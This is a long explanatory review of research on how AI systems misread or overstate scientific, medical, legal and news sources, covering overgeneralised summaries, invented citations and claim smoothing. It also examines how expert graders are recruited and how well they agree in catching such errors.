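Twenty of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could overgeneralise only the other 80. At its worst, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 of those 80.

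Newer versions mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also calculated a net rate, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of abstracts with one. On the medical abstracts, this rate rose from 31% for LLaMA 2 to 69% for LLaMA 3.3, and from about zero for Claude 2 to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception: its rate was 21%, compared with 45% for ChatGPT-4o.

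Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of shares. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, although the share of medical texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900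 summaries. However, the comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries and no LLaMA model. This is a subtle human misreading that a reader would need the paper's methods section to notice.

### Asking the model to be accurate

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate more than doubled, but LLaMA 3.3's barely changed and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the prompt produced longer summaries. One broad sentence is enough to count against a summary, so longer summaries could raise the rate even if each sentence were no more likely to be broad.

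Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, worked better than asking the model for accuracy. When Peters and Chin-Yee set it to 0 instead of 0.7, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%.

Specific instructions can also help. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials from their abstracts. The summaries gave the right sample size for 44.8% of 96 trials when the prompt was "Summarize this abstract", and for 85.4% when the prompt listed the items to report. Omitted items counted as wrong, so much of the gain probably came from fewer omissions. Listing the items may not change how strongly the model words the conclusion.

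### Newer models

None of the models in the table is current, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on 2026 models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the same three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broadening did not reliably appear. But Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and it used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own.

Two larger studies are only partly comparable. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on summarising a consensus statement on meniscus rehabilitation. The result in its title does not establish that the models and the experts were equally good. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) evaluated 1,800 summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of 200 clinical trials. Unsupported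 claims were the main failure for all three. However, an automatic model did the scoring, and an unsupported claim may be harmless background.

### Is it only simplification?

Grawitch mainly objects to judging a summary against the abstract's wording. Scientists generalise freely in the discussion sections of their papers, and readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, so a summary that goes beyond the abstract may be appropriate. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether any of the broader claims was warranted, and they accept that some such claims are.

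Their own data support the objection more strongly than Grawitch does. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, so the study treats broad conclusions as errors in summaries even though they are normal in *Nature* and *Science*. In the detailed results for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense for every model and prompt, so the headline rate is in effect a count of tense changes. One flagged summary, by DeepSeek, did little more than change "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, and it kept the restriction to adults with obesity.

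Distortions involving recommendations, which seem the most likely to affect what a doctor does, were rare. Given the plain request, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and did the reverse in 30.

Other flagged sentences contain more serious errors than their labels indicate. The ChatGPT-4o sentence about diabetes counts as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause, which is more serious and is the same error as in the made-up study of evening walks. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide an "effective and safe" option for young people with type 2 diabetes, but the researchers did not mention safety in their conclusion. They concluded that either of two once-weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks.

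Losing a qualifier matters when a reader would have used the information in it. "For osteoarthritis" matters because surgeons also replace hips after fractures, and those patients may have a different risk of clots. Words for certainty can matter just as much. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has conventions for them, which *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* explains. "Causes a large reduction" signals a large effect and high certainty, while "it is unclear if" signals very low certainty. A model that swaps one phrase for another changes the grade of the evidence, and a reader who doesn't know the convention won't notice.

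GPT-5 made errors of this sort when it answered clinical questions for *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it stated that there were no randomised trials but still answered yes. It also sometimes confused a confirmed lack of benefit with a lack of evidence, as in "The trial showed that the drug does not prevent heart attacks".

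#### What readers make of the wording

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people interpret such sentences. They showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a bare present-tense claim, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applies, the past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30.

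Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the bare claims more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models read them more broadly. The past tense also lowered the experts' ratings more than it lowered laypeople's. If lay raters give less weight to the difference between "lowers" and "lowered", they are less likely to mark a summary down for changing the tense. A broad reading can also be right. *Generics in science communication* notes that DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge, and one of the 18 conclusions was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events.

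The later experiment indicates that readers take hedged claims almost as narrowly as past-tense ones. This weakens the 2025 findings, because some of the summaries flagged there, including the one about enoxaparin, introduced the broad claim with "the study suggests". When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim 52% of the time.

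Participants also rated how likely they were to read more about a finding, share it or let it inform their thinking. Differences in wording changed those ratings by less than 0.1 points. Participants did not have to choose a treatment.

The best evidence that wording affects clinical judgment comes from research on human writing. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) describes a 2014 study of "spin", wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. Clinicians and researchers who read cancer abstracts with spin were more likely to rate the treatment as beneficial, even though the main result was not statistically significant. The study measured opinions about the treatment rather than prescriptions. About 60% of abstracts of trials with a non-significant main result contain spin, and a model that repeats it will pass any test that uses the abstract as its standard.

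### Errors marked by specialists

Other researchers have asked people with relevant training to mark errors directly, which avoids treating every change of tense as one. Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *PERCS*, had two physicians review and correct 2,000 GPT-4 summaries of biomedical abstracts. Their list of errors separates three things that a single accuracy score would merge:

- An omission leaves out a main outcome or a notable side effect.
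- A contradiction reports "no effect" when the drug reduced symptoms.
- An overstated conclusion turns "may help" into "proven cure".

They also cite a summary that has "FDA approved" where the abstract has "FDA allowed", which a reader unfamiliar with drug regulation would probably accept. Salvi and colleagues published the corrected summaries but no error rates. In *FactPICO* (2024), experts graded each result in a plain-language trial summary as accurate, vague or slightly inaccurate, inaccurate, or not mentioned, so that an omission did not count as a false statement.

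Where rates of distortion exist, they depend heavily on the unit, such as a single statement or a whole paper. For *SciZoom* (2026), two machine learning researchers checked 223 AI-written statements of what 50 papers had contributed, about 4.5 per paper. They found 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partially supported and none unsupported. If the partially supported statements were spread at random across the papers, roughly a third of the papers would have at least one.

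A member of Zorcic and colleagues' team compared 30 of their newsletter's summaries from September and October 2025 with the abstracts on seven facts, such as the sample size and the comparison group. Four facts were wrong (about 2% of the 210 possible checks), affecting between two and four summaries (7% to 13%). In an earlier set of 96, four summaries (4.2%) contained information that was not in the abstract. The seven facts did not include the certainty of the conclusion, so "prevents" in place of "may prevent" would not have counted as an error.

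In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel of three human experts and five language models put hallucinations at 9.6% in AI-written scientific summaries of cancer research and 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by experts. The two sets covered different papers, and plain-language summaries often have to add explanations that the paper doesn't contain, so the comparison is weak evidence about who misreads more. The human experts also disagreed considerably, with a kappa of 0.43, whereas Salvi's two physicians, who had first practised together on 32 summaries, agreed almost perfectly.

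Across these studies, models omit information far more often than they contradict the paper. An automatic check in *SciZoom* found a contradiction rate of 0.4% or less. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested GPT-5 and other models on questions about supplied papers on microbes and cancer. The models made few errors. Most were distortions rather than fabrications, and most came from smaller models. Omissions were more common, but most reflected a difference in emphasis.

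Changed certainty is the hardest of the three to quantify. The nearest figures are Peters and Chin-Yee's, which are calculated per summary and based on grammar. The change can also go in either direction. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues found AI summaries of medical evidence overstated some results and made others vaguer.

### More than one paper

A model that is given a paper to summarise cannot choose a bad source or overlook a later trial that overturned its findings, and it doesn't have to reconcile papers that disagree. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied models that do have to reconcile such papers. They call a claim "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower claim.

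In one example, an agent concluded that building images from discrete tokens, as a language model builds text, looked more promising than an approach centred on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One of the cited papers introduced Emu3, a token-based model whose images people preferred to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But the same paper reported a lower score for Emu3 on an automatic test, and another cited paper showed that token-based models do better only under certain conditions. An agent could summarise each paper correctly and still draw too strong a conclusion from them together.

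To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence against it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant material smoothing. Across four sets of questions, 85% to 93% of conclusions by Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply only to sentences that state a conclusion, and no specialist assigned the scores. Claude models were the most restrained with single abstracts, but a GPT model did better here, so a model that does well with one paper may not do well with many.

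In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026), ten specialists graded short literature reviews without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. They took one point off a score of 10 for each flaw. On correctness, the colleagues averaged 9.14 and Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12, but the flaws were of different kinds. For misinterpreting the literature, graders deducted an average of 0.18 points per review from the colleagues and, if the deductions add up to the score, 0.58 from Sonnet, about three times as much.

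Even attentive graders miss some of these errors. In the evaluation of *LitSumm*, a system that summarises the literature on RNA molecules, several people rated the same 50 summaries. Every rater caught the common failures, which involved references and the combining of sources, but only some caught the subtler errors.

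## Experts reading AI answers in their own field

An expert may accept a false statement because they don't know enough to recognise it, or because they know enough but don't check. Studies in which specialists read AI answers help to distinguish these two causes. Some specialists who had written the papers that the answers discussed still missed errors that a non-expert could have found by checking a library catalogue.

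### Ten scientists and their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied how scientists judge answers about their own publications. For each question, their system retrieved up to 60 related sentences from the papers and passed them to Mixtral, a small open model, with instructions to use only those sentences and cite a source for every claim.

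To draw up a list of error types, two scientists, one working on aircraft noise and the other on finding hidden flaws in materials, wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on every answer. The scientists then labelled the errors, and so did the team's language-technology specialist. Of the 49 different labels, 20 were used by both the scientists and the specialist, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the specialist. In an answer about testing a microphone array, for example, both noticed an omission, but only the scientist recognised that the missing step was the main first test and that the sequence of events was therefore wrong. A third scientist then helped merge the labels into 20 error patterns.

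In an answer about "BVI noise", the system misread the abbreviation and so discussed the wrong type of sound source. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which makes noise when a helicopter blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "boundary value problem", a term from mathematics. Its explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

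Ten other scientists, all recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then tried out the list. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote twelve questions and read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud. They began without any hints about what might be wrong. After that they worked through a checklist of 34 questions based on the list. The table gives the number of scientists who reported some of the errors in each round:

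| Error | Without prompting | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| False page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details, such as authors, titles or journals | 1 | 8 |

The zero for misinterpretation suggests that the last column counts only scientists who had not already reported the error. If so, nine of the ten had found false citation details by the end. But the paper's text lists only five scientists who found them with the checklist, which would make the total six. Either way, most who found such details did so only after a prompt.

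These errors were easy to check. The system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. One scientist noticed a false reference by chance, because it garbled the scientist's own name. Only one of the ten scientists set out to check citations unprompted. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the others did not know how often models invent such details, or did not have time to look them up.

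Memory most likely explains the contrast. The scientists could spot a misinterpretation just by reading the answer, because it contradicted what they remembered of their own work. Few people remember the volume and page numbers of the papers they cite, so a false reference goes unnoticed unless somebody looks it up.

Some answers did not answer the question, although every sentence in them was true. One scientist asked how diffractive optics (components that steer light with fine surface patterns) are made and received an accurate account of their properties and uses. Another asked for the results of an experiment and received its design goals. A judge that compares each sentence with its source would pass both answers.

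The ten-out-of-ten result means only that every scientist noticed at least one misinterpretation. Nobody counted the misinterpretations the scientists missed, so the study cannot give a detection rate. Every scientist also used the checklist second, and might have found some of the extra errors just by looking again. The study had no non-expert group, so it cannot show that laypeople with the same papers and two hours would have done worse.

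The study also does not give an error rate for AI answers in general, because Mixtral dates from 2023 and could not read figures, and the scientists wrote some of their questions specifically to trip it up. Readers would probably behave the same way with newer systems.

#### A false finding in a familiar paper

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a single case involving a much stronger model. Illingworth had co-written a paper and asked Claude to summarise it in April 2026. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study actually analysed poems about environmental change written in community workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

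Illingworth, the paper's author, noticed the error only because the paper was familiar. Anyone else could have found it by opening the paper, and even the title would have raised a doubt, because it mentions poetry and environmental change but not memory.

Illingworth now finds almost no invented references when using AI. The most common error is now a summary that overstates its source, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. This is one user's impression, but if it is typical, the remaining errors are the ones an expert's memory is most useful for catching.

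### Reviewers who passed invented citations

Expert peer reviewers also let invented references through. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found the citations in 53 (1.1%) of those it scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

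Readers needed no expertise to detect some of these citations. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that a link would follow. Another credited an article on virtual avatars to John Smith and Jane Doe. In total, 66 had no overlap with any real work, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as the correct authors with the wrong title. In four, the main fault was a valid identifier that led to someone else's paper.

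Ansari argues that reviewers missed the citations because each combined several deceptive features, such as a plausible title and a working link. The evidence for this is weak. All 100 citations had more than one type of fault, but the coding procedure required a primary and a secondary type for each. Ansari also offers a simpler explanation, that checking references isn't part of a reviewer's normal work. This fits the *GhostCite* survey, in which most reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly.

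The sample contains only citations that passed review. Reviewers may have caught others in papers that the conference rejected or the authors corrected, so we can't tell from the 100 cases what share reviewers catch. Ansari also acknowledges that the method would not detect a real citation that subtly misrepresents its source. Reviewers who know the literature may be good at noticing those, or may miss them just as often.

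### Physicists grading answers on superconductivity

The scientists at NASA each worked with a handful of papers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs' knowledge of an entire field, the study of cuprate superconductors. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, usually only at extremely low temperatures. Cuprates, which contain copper and oxygen, do so at up to about −140°C, and physicists still disagree about why. The evidence comes from four decades of experiments, and later work has overturned some of the results.

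A panel of twelve specialists wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles. The team assembled a library of 1,726 experimental papers from the references in these reviews and some newer papers. In December 2024, the team collected answers from six AI systems. Four of them, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, worked from the library.

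Nine specialists then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good on each of four criteria:

- Balance: does the answer present the competing views where the field disagrees?
- Completeness: does it cover the known experimental facts?
- Brevity: is it short and clear?
- Evidence: does it rest on trustworthy experiments and cite them properly?

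Two specialists also graded the relevance of images for the two systems that regularly supplied them. None of the criteria directly measures whether the answer is true. A misreading lowers the score only if the grader treats it as a fault in the evidence or the coverage, so a fluent and wide-ranging answer could contain one and still earn full marks.

#### The scores

Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that both library-based systems did better, particularly in giving comprehensive and well-supported answers. The statistical tests support this for NotebookLM, which scored significantly higher than every other system on balance, completeness and evidence. They only partly support it for the team's own system, which beat all four web-based systems on evidence but did not differ significantly from any of them on completeness.

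NotebookLM may have scored highest for balance partly because the team had told it to summarise the major perspectives on each question, which is very close to what the criterion rewards. Better sources may also have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Even people who ran the study describe one of its results in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues write that NotebookLM did marginally better on brevity. Venugopalan and Kim, who also co-wrote that paper, call it the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026). A reader of only one account would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

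#### What the specialists complained about

All six systems gave satisfactory answers to a question with a definite numerical answer, the doping level (in effect, the chemical composition) at which a particular change occurs in one cuprate. They did worse when they had to connect experiments. When asked for evidence of a quantum critical point (a kind of phase change at absolute zero), they tended to miss papers that did not use that term, even when the papers were in the library. The specialists had listed ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only some of them.

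The web-based systems also cited informal articles and mixed speculation with accepted results. The team's own system chose images largely by their captions and could not read quantities off the graphs.

One annotated answer by NotebookLM contains several faults that differ in how much a reader must know. The question concerned pairing symmetry, roughly how the binding between paired electrons varies with direction. The answer correctly named the dominant view, known as d-wave, but the specialists marked three problems:

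- It said that neutron scattering, among other measurements, had shown a uniform pattern in one cuprate. According to the specialists, neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry, and none of the cited sources mentions it.
- It treated an early proposal about another group of cuprates as a live alternative, although later papers in the library had superseded it.
- It cited two publications about materials that are not cuprates.

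A physicist in the field can doubt the neutron-scattering claim immediately. A non-expert could refute it by searching the cited papers for "neutron", but would need a reason to search. Anyone who reads the two publications with a list of cuprates at hand can spot the irrelevant materials.

Assessing the answer's treatment of the superseded proposal takes judgement as well as knowledge. The answer mentioned evidence against the proposal, so a grader who wanted balance might have approved. But it presented a settled question as open, and a reader has to know that physicists have settled it to notice the error. The instruction to present several perspectives may have encouraged this error.

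Guo and colleagues don't report how many answers contained false statements, so their study gives no misreading rate. They also warn that the systems they tested are out of date. However, they point out that an authoritative tone can keep non-experts from noticing a small inaccuracy, and this applies to newer systems too.

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach to superconductivity, using a language model to score how strongly each of about 18,000 highly cited papers supported nine proposed explanations. The scores formed a sensible map of the field. For example, papers that favoured magnetic fluctuations tended to rely on neutron scattering. The scores also changed little when the team reworded the prompts or, on a sample of 50 papers, used other models. But these checks only test whether the scores are stable, so they would not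 detect a misreading that every model makes.

### When experts choose the better answer

Asking experts which of two answers they prefer is quicker than grading each on a rubric, but it gives even less information about misreadings. OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers and writes answers with citations. *Nature* published a paper on it in February 2026. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, 16 experts with PhD-level training compared its answers with ones written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o.

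Length probably explains part of the experts' preference for OpenScholar's answers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that these averaged 1,447 words in one version and 706 in the other, compared with 424 for the human answers. The paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. Experts preferred ChatGPT's answers, which covered less, to the human ones only 31% of the time.

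At the same error rate, a longer answer also contains more mistakes. Suppose a human and a machine both misread a source in one sentence out of 50, and sentences average 20 words. A 424-word answer would contain about 0.4 misreadings and a 1,447-word answer about 1.4. An expert could reasonably prefer the longer answer for its coverage and still pick up more false statements from it.

OpenScholar seems to have solved much of the problem of invented references. According to UW-Madison Data Science, its citations are about as accurate as those of human experts, whereas GPT-4o on its own invented 78% to 90% of its citations. But human experts are an imperfect standard, since they misreport sources too. OpenScholar's developers also caution, according to Nature Asia (2026), that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

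### Legal authorities and news reports

In law, citing a real case that does not support the argument can do as much damage as citing one that never existed. Some vendors had promised legal research tools that were free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested that promise on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

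Their definition of a hallucination is broader than the usual one. It covers both answers that are wrong about the law and "misgrounded" answers, which cite a real authority that does not support the statement. A misgrounded answer could contain a wrong-paper citation, such as a case on an unrelated subject, or a subtle misreading, such as a distorted holding from a case on the right subject. The 17% to 33% range combines both with plain errors of law, so the share of subtle misreadings must be lower, by an unknown amount.

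The largest audit of news answers reports its faults separately. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria. These are the shares of answers with significant issues:

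| Fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

An answer can have a sourcing fault without misstating anything, because the category includes answers that gave no source as well as answers whose sources did not support the claim. Gemini also accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

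Accuracy faults concern what an answer says, but they include outdated information and invented details as well as distorted reports. The audit also checked whether the assistant had changed a direct quotation and whether it had added words that implied an opinion missing from the source. These two criteria are closer to altered meaning, but neither measures the share of answers that misread a relevant source.

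In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered with material from a Radio France segment but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which contained none of it. Anyone who followed the link could have found this sourcing error. Gemini also presented the segment as serious evidence, although it was satire. The Radio France journalist recognised the satire, but a reader who did not know the programme might have taken it seriously even with a transcript.

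The answers date from May and June 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one. The broader figure of 45% includes the other broadcasters' results, so it does not show a rise from 37%.

### Models within the range of expert opinion

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view comes from cancer research. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (August 2026) compared four models with specialists on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Three specialists from a group of seven assessed each paper with a long questionnaire, and the models filled in the same one.

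To test whether a model behaved like one more specialist, the team measured how far the three specialists agreed, then added the model's answers and measured again. If agreement fell, the model was an outlier. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano left overall agreement unchanged and raised it on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered overall agreement.

The Gemini models overrated evidence of causation. One paper reviewed public data and found that changes in mouse populations correlated with changes in breast cancer rates. The two models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on a list of criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. They had understood the paper but inferred far too much from a correlation, as in the made-up study of evening walks.

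Each model gave 75 written answers. Distortions or inventions appeared in none of the answers from the two larger models, two from Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven from GPT-5 Nano. For example, GPT-5 Nano misread a table of counts and wrongly claimed that one study lacked appropriate controls. A reader unfamiliar with laboratory methods might well have believed this and discounted a sound experiment.

These rates are much lower than most in the earlier sections, and the graders were specialists. But the task was easier in one respect, because each model was given the paper and answered specific questions. Zero errors in 75 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. The team looked for errors only in statements that the specialists had not made themselves, so it would not have counted a misreading that a model shared with a specialist.

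The finding "indistinguishable from experts" is based on only 24 papers, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. The higher agreement on multiple-choice questions is better evidence because it is a positive result. But agreement with specialists doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and all three specialists disagreed on 7.7% of those questions.

#### Contradictions that models missed

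The models did much worse at finding places where a paper contradicts itself. A clinician-scientist in training had found 13 such contradictions. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. But GPT-5 also found five that the trainee had missed.

When the team supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* attributes the earlier failures to limits on how much text a model can process. But the team had chosen models that could take in a whole paper, so they probably had difficulty noticing conflicts between distant passages. Like the models, the scientists at NASA sometimes missed errors because they had not looked in the right place, and they found many more false citations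 once a checklist directed them to the citations.

### What each rate counts

It would be tempting to average these results into a single rate of expert-detected errors, but they count different things:

| Source | Result | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 10 of 10 | Expert | Noticed at least one misinterpretation without prompting |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 1 of 10 | Expert | Noticed false citation details without prompting |
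| Ansari | 1.1% | Accepted paper | Contains at least one invented citation |
| Guo and colleagues | Scores from 0 to 2 | Answer, on one criterion | Quality, with no separate score for truth |
| UW-Madison Data Science | 51% and 70% | Pair of answers | Expert preferred OpenScholar's answer |
| Magesh and Surani | 17% to 33% | Answer | Wrong about the law, or cites a real authority that does not support it |
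| EBU | 31% | Answer | Significant sourcing fault |
| EBU | 20% | Answer | Significant accuracy fault |
| *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* | 0% to 9% | Answer about a supplied paper | Contains a distortion or invention |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search | About 30% | Claim | No cited source supports it |

Rates per claim and rates per answer differ even when the underlying errors are identical. If a model misreads its source in a share *q* of claims, and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one misreading is

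1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of claims in an answer. With *q* = 2%, about 10% of answers with 5 claims contain a misreading, but 33% of answers with 20 claims do.

The share of experts who noticed an error doesn't measure how common that error is. All ten scientists would have noticed a misinterpretation whether each had seen one glaring case in twelve answers or several in nearly every answer. Preferences don't measure how common errors are either, because an expert can prefer the less accurate of two answers.

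Converting everything to claims would not be enough either, since a reported rate also depends on the graders. If a share *p* of claims is flawed, graders with detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* will on average flag a share

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that 20% of claims are flawed. A grader with *s* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.10 flags 20% of all claims, which matches the true rate. A better grader, with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02, flags 19.6%. The two report almost the same error rate, although the first misses 40% of the flawed claims and the second misses 10%.

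## How studies find, pay and check expert graders

The measured error rate of AI answers depends on who grades them, and "expert" can mean anyone from a recent graduate to someone who wrote the cited paper. Research teams' recruitment methods differ in how closely they match a grader's knowledge to the answer's topic. Fewer people qualify when a study requires a closer match.

### A degree in the subject

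The easiest method is to hire people with the right degree through an online work platform. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) did this for HaluQuestQA, a set of 698 Reddit questions, each with one answer by a Reddit user and one by GPT-4. They searched the platform Prolific for native English speakers aged 22 to 32 in the US and UK who had a degree in one of seven subjects. Candidates graded ten pilot questions, and the researchers kept three people per subject. These 21 graders marked faulty passages, explained each fault and chose the better answer.

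Each grader handled 35 to 50 questions, and each subject had about 100, so most questions had only one grader. The agreement figures come from about 15% of the questions. Agreement ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale that works like kappa. These figures measure agreement about which answer was better, so two physicists could notice the same errors and still disagree because they differed on how much those errors mattered.

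The age limit is odd for a study of experts because it excludes almost everyone with more than ten years' experience. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, also required work in the subject, such as teaching it. They hired 13 people for seven fields, but only one each for chemistry, law and computing, so they could not measure agreement between graders in those three fields.

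When the task is narrower, graders' expertise can be matched more closely to the material. *SurveyForge* (2025) had 20 computer scientists with PhD-level training assess 100 machine-written literature surveys. After a training session, they spent one to three hours on each survey. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the outlines and 0.71 for the content.

*M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims against evidence that includes images, still used this design, recruiting 92 people through Prolific. Medical graders needed a graduate degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences. General science graders needed a graduate degree in any field of science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a mathematician could have checked a claim about cell biology.

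### A profession

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which tests models on conversations about health, relies on practising physicians. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 of them wrote 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something an answer should contain or avoid.

Some of these physicians also graded answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

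The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but chance could account for much of this agreement because they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders.

HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and the same range between physicians and GPT-4.1, which does the routine grading. Borgohain and Mariathas found agreement of 70% to 81% across seven groups of criteria, so the two ranges must use different measures. Either way, physicians often disagree with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard for GPT-4.1.

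Replacing a few unusual graders would not reduce disagreement much. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. If the same holds for cited claims, giving graders the full source may improve agreement more than stricter screening would.

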